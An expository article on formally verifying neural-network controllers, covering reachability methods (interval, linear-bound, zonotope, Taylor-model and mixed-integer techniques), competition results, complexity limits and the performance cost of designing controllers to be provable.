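# Designing learned controllers to be verifiable, and what it costs in capability

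## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

A controller is a device or program that measures a system at intervals and chooses an action to steer it. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are controllers. In a learned controller, a neural network chooses the action. The numbers inside that network come from training, on recorded examples or by trial and error, rather than from an engineer's derivation. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces the idea to the 1960s. Faster hardware and better training methods have since made it practical for drones, self-driving cars and legged robots.

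To verify a learned controller is to prove mathematically that the system it controls will meet a stated requirement from every starting state in an allowed set. Unlike testing, a proof also covers runs that nobody has tried. Such proofs are difficult for neural networks, so engineers often modify the network until the proof succeeds, and the modified network may perform worse.

### A car that keeps its distance

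Developers of verification tools run them every year on a shared set of problems, in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe one problem that is small enough to follow in full. One car follows another along a road, and a network controls the car behind. The *plant*, meaning the system under control, is the pair of cars. Its *state* is the list of numbers that fix its condition at one moment: the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car. That makes six variables, so the *state dimension* is six. For each car the plant equations are

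x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where a prime marks a rate of change and c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands. The last equation makes the real acceleration chase the commanded one with a short lag, less a little air drag.

The network takes five numbers (the cruising speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed) and outputs one, the commanded acceleration. It has five layers of 20 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the *activation function*. The neurons in a layer all take the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. In matrix form, layer i computes its outputs as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds the biases and σ is the activation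 function.

Without the activation, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear formula. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, work with the three usual choices:

- ReLU, max(0, x), leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero.
- The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1/4.
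- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1, with a slope of at most 1.

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, meaning its graph is made of flat pieces, while sigmoid and tanh networks compute smooth functions. Some proof methods work only on piecewise linear networks.

Every 0.1 seconds the network reads the state and issues a command, which stays constant until the next reading while the cars keep moving. The plant and controller form a *closed loop* because the network's output changes the state, and the changed state is its next input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes this loop as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)), where f is the plant's motion over one control step and π is the network.

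In the test scenario, the car in front starts to brake. The cars begin between 79 and 100 metres apart, at speeds within two narrow ranges. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, a total of about 52 metres at the start. The guarantee covers a period, called the *horizon*, of five seconds, or fifty control steps. All four tools in the 2026 round proved that the controller maintains the required gap, and the slowest took just over three seconds.

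### What a requirement looks like

The car problem has an *avoid* requirement, meaning that no trajectory may enter an unsafe state. Under a *reach* requirement, every trajectory must arrive in a goal set within the horizon. Robots usually have to meet both. In the competition's navigation problem, a robot starts in a small square around the point (3, 3) and must be in a unit square around the origin six seconds later. It must also avoid an obstacle on the straight line between the two squares.

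Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the combined *reach-avoid* property as a pair of formulas. Let I be the set of starting states, T the number of steps in the horizon, G the goal set and A(t) the unsafe states at step t. Let Rₜ(S) be the *reachable set*, all the states that the closed loop can be in at step t after starting somewhere in S. The system is safe if

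for every x in I there is a step t ≤ T with Rₜ({x}) ⊆ G, and

for every step t ≤ T, Rₜ(I) ∩ A(t) = ∅.

A single starting state x can lead to many states, because the plant model may include disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that take any value within a stated range. Under the first formula, all of these states must land in the goal, but the arrival time can differ between starting states. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version in which the entire reachable set must lie inside the goal at the final step.

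Neither formula covers anything after step T, but some systems, such as an insulin pump or a power grid, have to stay within limits for as long as they run. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the safe set as the starting states from which a controller can keep the system out of failure indefinitely. Proofs of indefinite safety generally use a *certificate*, a function of the state whose properties rule out failure without anyone having to follow trajectories. Engineers may also want asymptotic stability, which means that trajectories starting near a chosen point, such as a pole balanced upright, stay near it and converge to it over time. The competition uses a finite-time substitute, in which a cart must have its pole within 0.001 radians of upright after eight seconds and hold it there for two more.

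### Three verdicts

A verification tool returns "verified" when it has a proof, "falsified" when it has a counterexample (a starting state whose trajectory breaks the requirement), and "unknown" when it has neither. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a tool *sound* if the property holds whenever the tool reports that it does. A *complete* tool never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound.

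A tool often returns "unknown" because of its own limits. Most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set certain to contain every state the system can reach. If this set includes an unsafe state, the tool cannot tell whether the system can actually reach that state. For example, JuliaReach could not settle a verification problem for a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables, but CORA verified the same controller in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes. Better engineering will remove some of these failures but not all of them. *ReachNN* (2019) points out that reachability for neural-network-controlled systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system can reach a given state. Complete methods exist for a ReLU network on its own, but the problem is NP-complete and no known method is fast on every instance.

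Soundness guarantees can also fail in practice. *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies test problems with known counterexamples to expose bugs that a verifier's code may contain even when its design is correct. Verifiers also reason about a network in full-precision arithmetic, while the deployed copy computes slightly differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

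Simulation scales far better than proof, and industry relies on it. A single bad trajectory is enough to refute a requirement, though CORA recomputes that trajectory with guaranteed error bounds because the simulator's rounding could have produced the violation. Simulation cannot establish that a requirement holds, because the allowed starting states form a continuum and any finite sample leaves almost all of them untested.

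*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) shows how often simulation can miss a controller's failures. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its early prototype compressed a large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters with random starts, each batch the size of an earlier evaluation. When the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch had about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found nothing wrong with an unsafe system. Their own method, which works backwards from the collision states, usually produced a counterexample in under a minute.

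### The network alone and the network in the loop

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns *open-loop* properties, which state that if the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. A well-known one for ACAS Xu requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Checking it involves only one pass through the network and no model of the aircraft's motion. *Closed-loop* verification must also account for how quickly the aircraft turns and what the networks will advise each second afterward. Everett explains that this is harder because any slack in the bounds on one output feeds into the next input, so it compounds with time.

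Passing the open-loop checks does not make the aircraft safe. In one of Bak and Tran's counterexamples, a faster intruder approaches from behind. The slower aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back into that path.

An open-loop check, which looks only at the network, can help prove that the whole system is safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, describes a method called VerSAILLE in which engineers first prove, without any network, that the plant stays safe forever if every action stays within a certain envelope. An open-loop tool then checks that the network's output always stays inside the envelope, and the guarantee applies to any network that passes. The tool doesn't analyze the plant's physics, so the first proof has to cover it.

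### What a proof takes for granted

Every closed-loop proof shows that a controller meets a written requirement for a given plant model and a bounded set of starting states. In the car-following example, the theorem covers five seconds of driving, one braking command by the car in front, and a few ranges of starting position and speed. It does not cover harder braking or a third car cutting in. The requirement also does not include making progress, so a car that stopped and stayed still would satisfy it.

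Small modelling choices can change whether a controller passes verification. Three of the competition's tools verified a controller that must swing a pendulum into a target range of angles within half a second, with each command held for 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that updates its command continuously. Under that model the same network fails, because from one corner of the starting set the pendulum reaches the target range too late.

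Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make a counterexample more convincing, since the collision can't be blamed on difficult conditions, but they make a safety proof less applicable to real flights, where some pilots will hesitate and some intruders will turn. Everett and colleagues include bounded sensor noise and disturbances in their model, which makes the proof more realistic but also enlarges the set of states it must show to be safe.

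### Capability cost

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) refer to a "gap between expressiveness and certifiability", meaning that the flexibility that makes networks good controllers also makes them hard to prove anything about. Engineers can close the gap by designing the controller to be verifiable. The *capability cost* is the performance, or the range of tasks, lost compared with a controller built without that restriction.

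The most direct loss of capability is a lower *return*, the total reward a controller collects on its task. Bak and Tran made verifying ACAS Xu tractable by rounding the aircraft's state to a grid before the networks read it, so a proof only has to run the networks on finitely many inputs. They say this usually reduces the controller's performance slightly.

Restricting the region of operation can reduce capability much more. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed in the design range, but only when the aircraft under control flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and its design range begins at 100. Their only proof at lower speeds fixed the aircraft under control at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. CORA verified the cart-and-pole controller only after the starting set was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves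 under 3 per cent of the volume. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor controller only from a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, but CORA verified the same network from the full set. The tool caused that reduction, so undoing it would not have required redesigning the controller. Such a reduction becomes a real loss of capability if the operator has to stay inside the region that the available tool can verify.

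Some tasks are still beyond current verification tools. No tool in the 2026 competition proved a spacecraft-docking controller safe over its full starting set, although it appears safe in simulation, and Everett lists controllers that work from camera or lidar data among the open problems. Training a controller to be verifiable can also take more computation. One of the two navigation controllers learned from whole sets of states instead of single points, which makes it easier to verify but adds computation to every training update.

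These losses have no common unit, and return is an awkward measure of any of them because it averages over typical runs, while a proof concerns the worst one. A verified controller might score lower on average and still be the right one to use in an aircraft. How much capability must a designer give up for a guarantee? Which ways of designing for verification allow the most to be proved with the least loss? Does any of this carry over from cars and pendulums to the large AI models for which people now want guarantees?

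## How do tools compute where a controlled system can go?

A reachability tool runs the closed loop on a whole set of states at once. It keeps an over-approximation of that set in a shape that is easy to store and update, such as a box. The tools differ mainly in the shape they use and in how much of the relationship between the state and the network's command they preserve.

### One control step

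The tool begins with an enclosure of the current states and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Bound the network's output over every state in the enclosure.
2. Pair the states with the commands the network might give for them.
3. Push the pairs through the plant equations for one control period.
4. Enclose the result, which becomes the starting set for the next cycle.

Kochdumper and colleagues handle the third item by treating the command as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. They can then use an ordinary reachability algorithm for differential equations between two sensor readings. The algorithm returns the set of states possible at the end of the period and the set of all states the plant may pass through on the way. The tool checks the second set against the unsafe region, since a car could come too close between readings. Other tools replace the differential equation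 with a one-step formula such as forward Euler, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt. Their proofs cover the formula but not what the real system does between steps.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show by induction that the cycle is sound. Suppose the enclosure at step k contains every state the system can reach at that step. The next enclosure contains every state the closed loop can move to from any point in the current one, including the points it can actually reach. So the next enclosure contains every state reachable at step k+1.

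The induction does not limit how far the enclosure extends beyond the states the system can reach, and this excess compounds with every cycle. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that updating the command more often usually improves performance, but it also adds cycles over the same stretch of time, so more error accumulates. A designer who wants a proof therefore has a reason to make the controller update less often. The paper's method avoids the unrolling. It fits a linear model to the network in each small region of the state space and adds an error term large enough to cover the difference between the two.

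### Interval bounds

An example small enough to work by hand shows where the spare room comes from. The state is a single number x, the command is c, and the plant is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.5c.

The controller has two neurons:

c = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

At least one of the two terms is always zero, and the formula gives c = −x for every x. The closed loop is therefore xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ. Starting from [−1, 1], the true reachable set halves at every step, and after ten steps its radius is about 0.001.

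Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. Over the starting set, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each ReLU ranges over [0, 1] and their difference over [−1, 1]. The plant equation then gives [−1, 1] + 0.5·[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]. The enclosure grows by half in this step, although the true set shrinks by half. After ten steps, the enclosure's radius is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

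The network's bounds are correct, because the command c does range over [−1, 1]. The error comes from the addition, which allows x and c to both be 1 even though c is −1 whenever x is 1. A stabilising controller works by opposing the state, so an analysis that ignores this link will often compute ever-growing bounds for a stable system.

Intervals are still attractive because they are so cheap. The toolbox that Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) describe in *immrax* builds on them, and it recovers part of the link through derivatives. Its basic method chains the interval rules for each elementary operation, as above. An alternative bounds the derivatives of the whole function over the box X and uses

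f(X) ⊆ J(X)·(X − x₀) + f(x₀),

where J(X) holds the derivative bounds and x₀ is a point in the box, usually its centre. The derivative of the closed loop includes the controller's opposing slope, so some of the cancellation survives. This is not always the tighter choice. For the function (x₁ + x₂)² with both inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the basic method gave [0, 0.04] and the derivative method gave [−0.08, 0.08].

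For continuous plants, immrax replaces each state variable with two, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. A single simulated trajectory of this doubled system bounds every trajectory of the original. The 2024 version did not bound floating-point rounding errors, so strictly speaking its guarantees hold only in exact arithmetic.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the link by bounding the command with linear functions of the state instead of constants. The best-known version is CROWN, the core of the α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues explain for control engineers. It needs a pair of lines for each neuron. When the input z of a ReLU lies between l, which is below zero, and u, which is above zero, the lines are

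αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin. If the input cannot change sign, the neuron is simply linear and the bounds are exact.

The tool finds an upper bound on the network's output by working backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats until only the input variables remain. This takes about as long as one backward pass in training. Computing the lines requires l and u for every neuron, which the tool can get by running the same procedure on the part of the network that feeds that neuron. Sines, products and other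 plant terms also have bounding lines or planes, so the tool can treat the network and plant together as one function.

In the worked example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. With α = 1/2, the bounds on the command are

−x − 0.5 ≤ c ≤ −x + 0.5.

As a description of the command alone, this is worse than the interval, since it allows values up to 1.5. But it contains the term −x, which cancels half of x in the plant equation:

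0.5xₜ − 0.25 ≤ xₜ₊₁ ≤ 0.5xₜ + 0.25.

If the state is in [−1, 1], the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The radius of this bound shrinks by a quarter at every step, to about 0.056 after ten. This is still more than fifty times the true radius, but small enough to show that the system settles near zero.

The same algebra for a general α multiplies the radius by 1 − α/2 at each step, so the lower slope matters a great deal:

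| Bounds | Radius after one step | Radius after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | 58 |
| Linear, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, α = 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if the search goes poorly, only looser.

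### Splitting into cases

If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, suppose the tool splits the starting set at zero. On [0, 1] the first neuron is always off and the second is always on, so the linear bounds give c = −x exactly and the next state lies in [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0], and together they make up the true set. The same split helps intervals much less. On [0, 1] they give a command in [−1, 0] and a next state in [−0.5, 1], because they still ignore how c depends on x within each half.

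A tool can split the range of an input variable, or it can split an undecided ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. Splitting a ReLU adds a condition on a neuron inside the network, which ordinary CROWN cannot use. The extension β-CROWN adds this condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0 and tunes β along with the slopes.

How well splitting works depends heavily on where the tool cuts. The simplest rule is to halve the widest input range. Li and colleagues often prefer a rule that multiplies each range's width by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, and cuts the range with the largest product. Their verifier first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single pass of linear bounds, and starts splitting only if both fail. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once, which is enough to try every on-off combination for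 only about fifteen undecided neurons, since each neuron doubles the count.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

Some tools store the set itself in a richer shape than a box. A *zonotope* is the set of all points

g₀ + q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + qₘgₘ,

where g₀ is the centre, the other g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each factor q ranges over [−1, 1]. If two state variables depend on the same factor, the zonotope records that they move together. Rotating, stretching or adding linear terms changes the generators and introduces no error.

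A ReLU is not linear, so the tool replaces it with a line of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new factor to cover the error. In the worked example, this gives a next state in [−0.75, 0.75], the same as linear bounds with α = 1/2. A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre. Networks and plants often bend a set into a curved, non-convex shape, so a zonotope that encloses the set must also include the space inside the curve.

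Polynomial zonotopes, which the tool CORA uses, can follow the bend because they also allow powers and products of the factors. Kochdumper and colleagues give this example in two dimensions:

(4 + 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₁³p₂ + q₁,  4 + 2p₂ + 2p₁³p₂),

with p₁, p₂ and q₁ each between −1 and 1. CORA replaces a neuron with a parabola instead of a line. For a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1 it can use 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.25, and the band that covers the remaining error is half as wide as the straight-line band. In the worked example both neurons depend on the same factor, so their squared terms cancel and the next state lies in [−0.625, 0.625].

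Preserving these dependencies makes the formula grow with every layer. CORA has to merge terms from time to time, which loses some dependencies, and it uses approximate limits on each neuron's input because exact ones would take too long to compute. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) also aims to preserve these dependencies. Its method labels each factor with a symbol that the network and the plant share over many steps. The method has a linear version and a polynomial one.

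### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. It suits plant equations, which are usually smooth and contain many sines and products. The remainder doesn't record how the error depends on the starting state, and it can grow quickly as the tool passes it from one step to the next.

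Kochdumper and colleagues blame remainder growth for the slowness of two older tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. On the car-following problem with a tanh network, the published times were 1,512 seconds for Verisig 2.0, 312 for POLAR, and 2 for polynomial zonotopes. The times come from separate papers and different settings, so the exact ratios mean little, but hardware alone can't explain so large a gap.

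Wide sets cause a different problem, which more computation does not fix. A Taylor series matches a function at one point and converges only as far as the nearest place in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For the standard sigmoid expanded around zero, that distance is π, and it shrinks in proportion as the sigmoid gets steeper. If the set extends beyond that distance, adding terms makes the enclosure worse. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], Xie and Alanwar found that a degree-10 Taylor polynomial gave an enclosure about 30 million times too wide. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the function over the whole interval, gave one 1.3 times too wide.

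They prove that for such functions no Taylor degree can certify sets beyond a fixed width, while the width that Chebyshev polynomials can certify grows with the degree. Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" verdicts into proofs without changing the controller. A designer using a Taylor-based tool might have softened a sharp switch in the controller to get the same proof, and so given up capability unnecessarily. Every tool that entered the competition's separate category for nonlinear systems in the last five years was Taylor-based.

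### Mixed-integer encodings

Each method so far replaces an undecided ReLU with something simpler. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent it exactly. For input z, output y and a switch s that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·s,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and setting s = 0 forces y = 0. A solver bounds the next state by maximising and then minimising it subject to these constraints for every neuron. In the worked example, it returns exactly 0.5 and −0.5.

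The solver also uses branch and bound. It first lets each switch s take fractional values, so the highest y the constraints allow is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as in CROWN. It then tries both values of the switches, which makes the result exact and takes most of the computing time.

The plant equations need a further approximation because they are rarely piecewise linear. OvertPoly, the tool from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), breaks these equations into functions of one variable and encloses each function between two chains of straight segments. Chords bound a function from above and tangents bound it from below where it curves upwards, and the reverse holds where it curves downwards. Shorter segments give tighter bounds but a larger program. The tool then combines the pieces into an enclosure for the full equation. OvertPoly accepts ReLU controllers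 but not sigmoid or tanh ones, because the encoding of the network is exact only for piecewise linear activations.

### One step at a time or the whole horizon at once

A tool that boxes the states after every step discards any relation between the state variables, and any relation between the present state and the starting one. Akinwande and colleagues call this *concrete* reachability. Boxing makes no difference to the linear bounds in the worked example, because a connected set of single numbers is always an interval. In two dimensions, it can make the enclosure much too large. For example, if a plant only rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, a box drawn around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the enclosure is 16 times too wide, even though the true set has returned to where it began.

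*Symbolic* reachability avoids this by expressing each later state through linear bounds in the starting state and the disturbances. The eight rotations then combine into no rotation, and the enclosure stays exact. The calculation is larger because it covers many copies of the network and the plant at once. It also needs a bounded range for every neuron and plant term at each step before it can compute their linear bounds, so tools tend to run the concrete analysis first and use its boxes as those ranges.

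### How the competition tools combine the parts

The four tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare make different choices about the network, the plant and the point where the two meet.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. The set of commands keeps the same factors as the set of states, so CORA preserves the dependence between them when it combines the two sets. Before attempting a proof, CORA simulates random runs to look for violations.

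JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. At each control step it has to enclose a Taylor model in a zonotope, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that this conversion loses dependencies.

CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but it bounds the network with CROWN. It substitutes those linear bounds into the Taylor models symbolically, which preserves much of the link between the state and the network's output. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the tool splits the set of states and works on the pieces in parallel.

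In the competition, immrax runs two algorithms. One combines CROWN bounds on the network with the doubled system of lower and upper limits. The other follows a single central trajectory and carries a polytope, a shape with flat faces, along with it.

A tool that uses one representation for everything can analyze the network and plant jointly, but it has to analyze the network with methods that came from control theory and were not designed for large networks. A tool with separate representations can use the best method for each, but it risks losing information whenever it passes results from one to the other.

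### CLIPPER: splitting the plant as well as the network

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tried to combine joint reasoning with fast network analysis. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, represents the whole horizon as one graph, with a copy of the controller and the plant for every step. It takes OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant terms and loosens each one to one plane below and one above, with adjustable slopes. These planes have the same form as CROWN's lines for a neuron, so CLIPPER can pass linear bounds through both the network and the plant. Because the network no longer needs an exact encoding, the controller can again use sigmoid and tanh activations.

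The algorithm keeps a list of problems, which at first holds only one, covering all the starting states and disturbances. It takes a problem from the list and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the requirement, it discards the problem. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and adds both halves to the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

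CLIPPER can split on a neuron, as network verifiers do, or on a state variable at any step of the horizon. Splitting on a car's heading at step 15, for example, tightens every plant bound that depends on the heading at that step. CLIPPER must then recompute the bounds for the rest of the horizon in each half. It chooses between the two kinds of split by using the gradient of the final bound to estimate how much each would improve that bound.

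Two experiments tested these choices. With a limit of 96 pieces, cuts in the middle of the horizon gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cuts in the starting set alone, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer. The other experiment tested the single planes on a simple car model, in which the plant multiplies speed by the cosine or sine of the heading. Bounding each product as one function took 12 seconds. Breaking it into elementary operations took 88 seconds but gave a set 3.3 times smaller. CLIPPER uses the faster method and relies on splitting to offset the looser bounds.

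It still reports the states at each step as a box, so the rotation problem remains. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA is faster on systems whose heading turns.

### FABRIC: working from both ends

A tool can also shorten the forward calculation by working backwards from the goal or the unsafe set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) divides the horizon into forward and backward steps. Backward steps take more computation because a network gives a command for each state but no formula for recovering the state from the command. In the paper's experiments, at least three quarters of the horizon is forward. The simple car model, for example, uses 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps.

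To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, the tool needs to find every state that could enter that set within B steps under some disturbance. It computes an over-approximation by solving mixed-integer programs for the smallest and largest value of each state variable among states whose successor can be unsafe. These bounds form a box. The tool then solves the programs again inside the box, where its plant enclosures are tighter, and repeats until the box stops shrinking. The system is safe if all the forward sets miss the unsafe set and the last one also misses these backward sets.

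To prove that a system reaches a goal, the tool looks for a set containing only states that are guaranteed to reach the target whatever the disturbance does, even if the set omits some of them. It first guesses such a set, for example by shrinking an outer box or by fitting a box inside a cloud of sampled states that succeed. A forward analysis then checks that everything in the guess lands in the target, so the guess needs no guarantee of its own. If the last forward set fits inside the set that passed, every trajectory reaches the goal.

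In the worked example, suppose the system must be in [−0.1, 0.1] after six steps. Six forward steps with α = 1/2 end with a radius of 0.178, which is too wide. Two exact backward steps enlarge the target to [−0.4, 0.4], and four forward steps end with a radius of 0.316, which fits. This works only because the backward steps are more precise than the forward ones. If the tool had checked them with the same loose bounds, the enlarged target would have a radius of only 0.178, and the proof would fail again.

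## Where do the tools fail as systems grow?

Verifying a controller gets harder when it has more neurons, when the guarantee covers more control steps, or when the plant has more state variables. Each causes a different problem, so a designer who wants a proof needs to know which one is preventing it. Some of the difficulty is inherent in the mathematical problem, so no tool can avoid it. The rest comes from the loose bounds that current tools compute.

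### What complexity theory rules out

A small ReLU network can encode a hard logic puzzle. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The result is 0 when c is true and a and b are false, which is the only way to break the clause, and 1 in the other seven cases. Fractional inputs could satisfy a clause without being true or false, so the network also needs a penalty for each variable,

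ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. For a puzzle with m clauses, add the clause terms and subtract the penalties. The output reaches m if the inputs solve the puzzle and stays below m otherwise. Proving that the output always stays below m therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, like 3-SAT. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but a fast way of finding solutions would also give a fast way of solving every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Froese, Grillo and Skutella showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that verification remains hard even with one hidden layer, one output and any input region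 that has some volume. Shrinking the starting set can make a particular controller easier to verify, but the worst case remains hard.

One complete method checks each flat piece of the network's graph. Each check is easy because the network is linear there, but the number of pieces can grow as nʰᵈ for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each. Adding layers or inputs raises the exponent. The competition's simple car model has a controller with four inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, so its graph can have up to 2.6 billion pieces. That is far fewer than the 2⁵⁰⁰ on-off patterns of its neurons, because no input produces most of those patterns.

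*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the network can have any number of layers. Approximating a network's maximum output within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. A fast tool such as CROWN must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks, unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

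Some design restrictions remove the difficulty. A network's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, even with one hidden layer, but for an input-convex network, whose graph only curves upwards, it takes polynomial time under one common measure of distance.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues also argued that working through the flat pieces is close to the best possible method. Their argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a faster algorithm, which refuted the hypothesis. A second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core an AI model had found on 16 October without human input. Results derived from the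 hypothesis have lost their proofs but could still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A much better method might now exist, but the refutation does not provide one. Verification is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

OpenAI's algorithm will not speed up verifiers in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A verifier would also have to translate its problem into a 3-SAT formula before using the algorithm. Fortnow notes that for problems such as the travelling salesman, this translation adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no speedup. Translating a network's weights and sums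 into true-or-false variables would probably add too many variables as well.

Adding the plant can turn an NP-complete problem into an undecidable one. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite a 1995 proof by Henzinger and colleagues that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems. A hybrid system's state changes continuously but can also jump, as when an aircraft switches from one advisory to another.

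These theorems describe the worst case, and a trained controller may be far from it. They explain why no tool succeeds on every problem, but they do not predict which controllers will be hard to verify.

### More neurons

Bounding a larger network takes more time, but usually not prohibitively more. The bigger problem is lost precision. If a ReLU is undecided, meaning its input can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, CROWN's upper line is too high by as much as −lu/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 1 the excess is 1/2, and doubling the range doubles it. The excess from one layer widens the input ranges of the next, which leaves more neurons undecided and makes their lines looser. Splitting undecided neurons removes the error, but each split can double the number of cases to check.

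None of the controllers in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. An airplane controller has the most inputs, 12, and the most outputs, 6. These are the sizes of the test problems, not measured limits of the tools, and Sasaki and colleagues ask for larger networks in future rounds.

The organisers contrast these controllers with the networks in VNN-COMP, a separate competition for open-loop properties. Some of the networks that tools can analyze in isolation are larger than any in the closed-loop competition. The developers of CROWN-Reach say that its bound propagation can handle very large networks on graphics processors, but its Taylor models run on ordinary processors. Sasaki and colleagues say that open-loop tools still can't handle many of the very large networks used in practice, such as those that outline objects in medical images.

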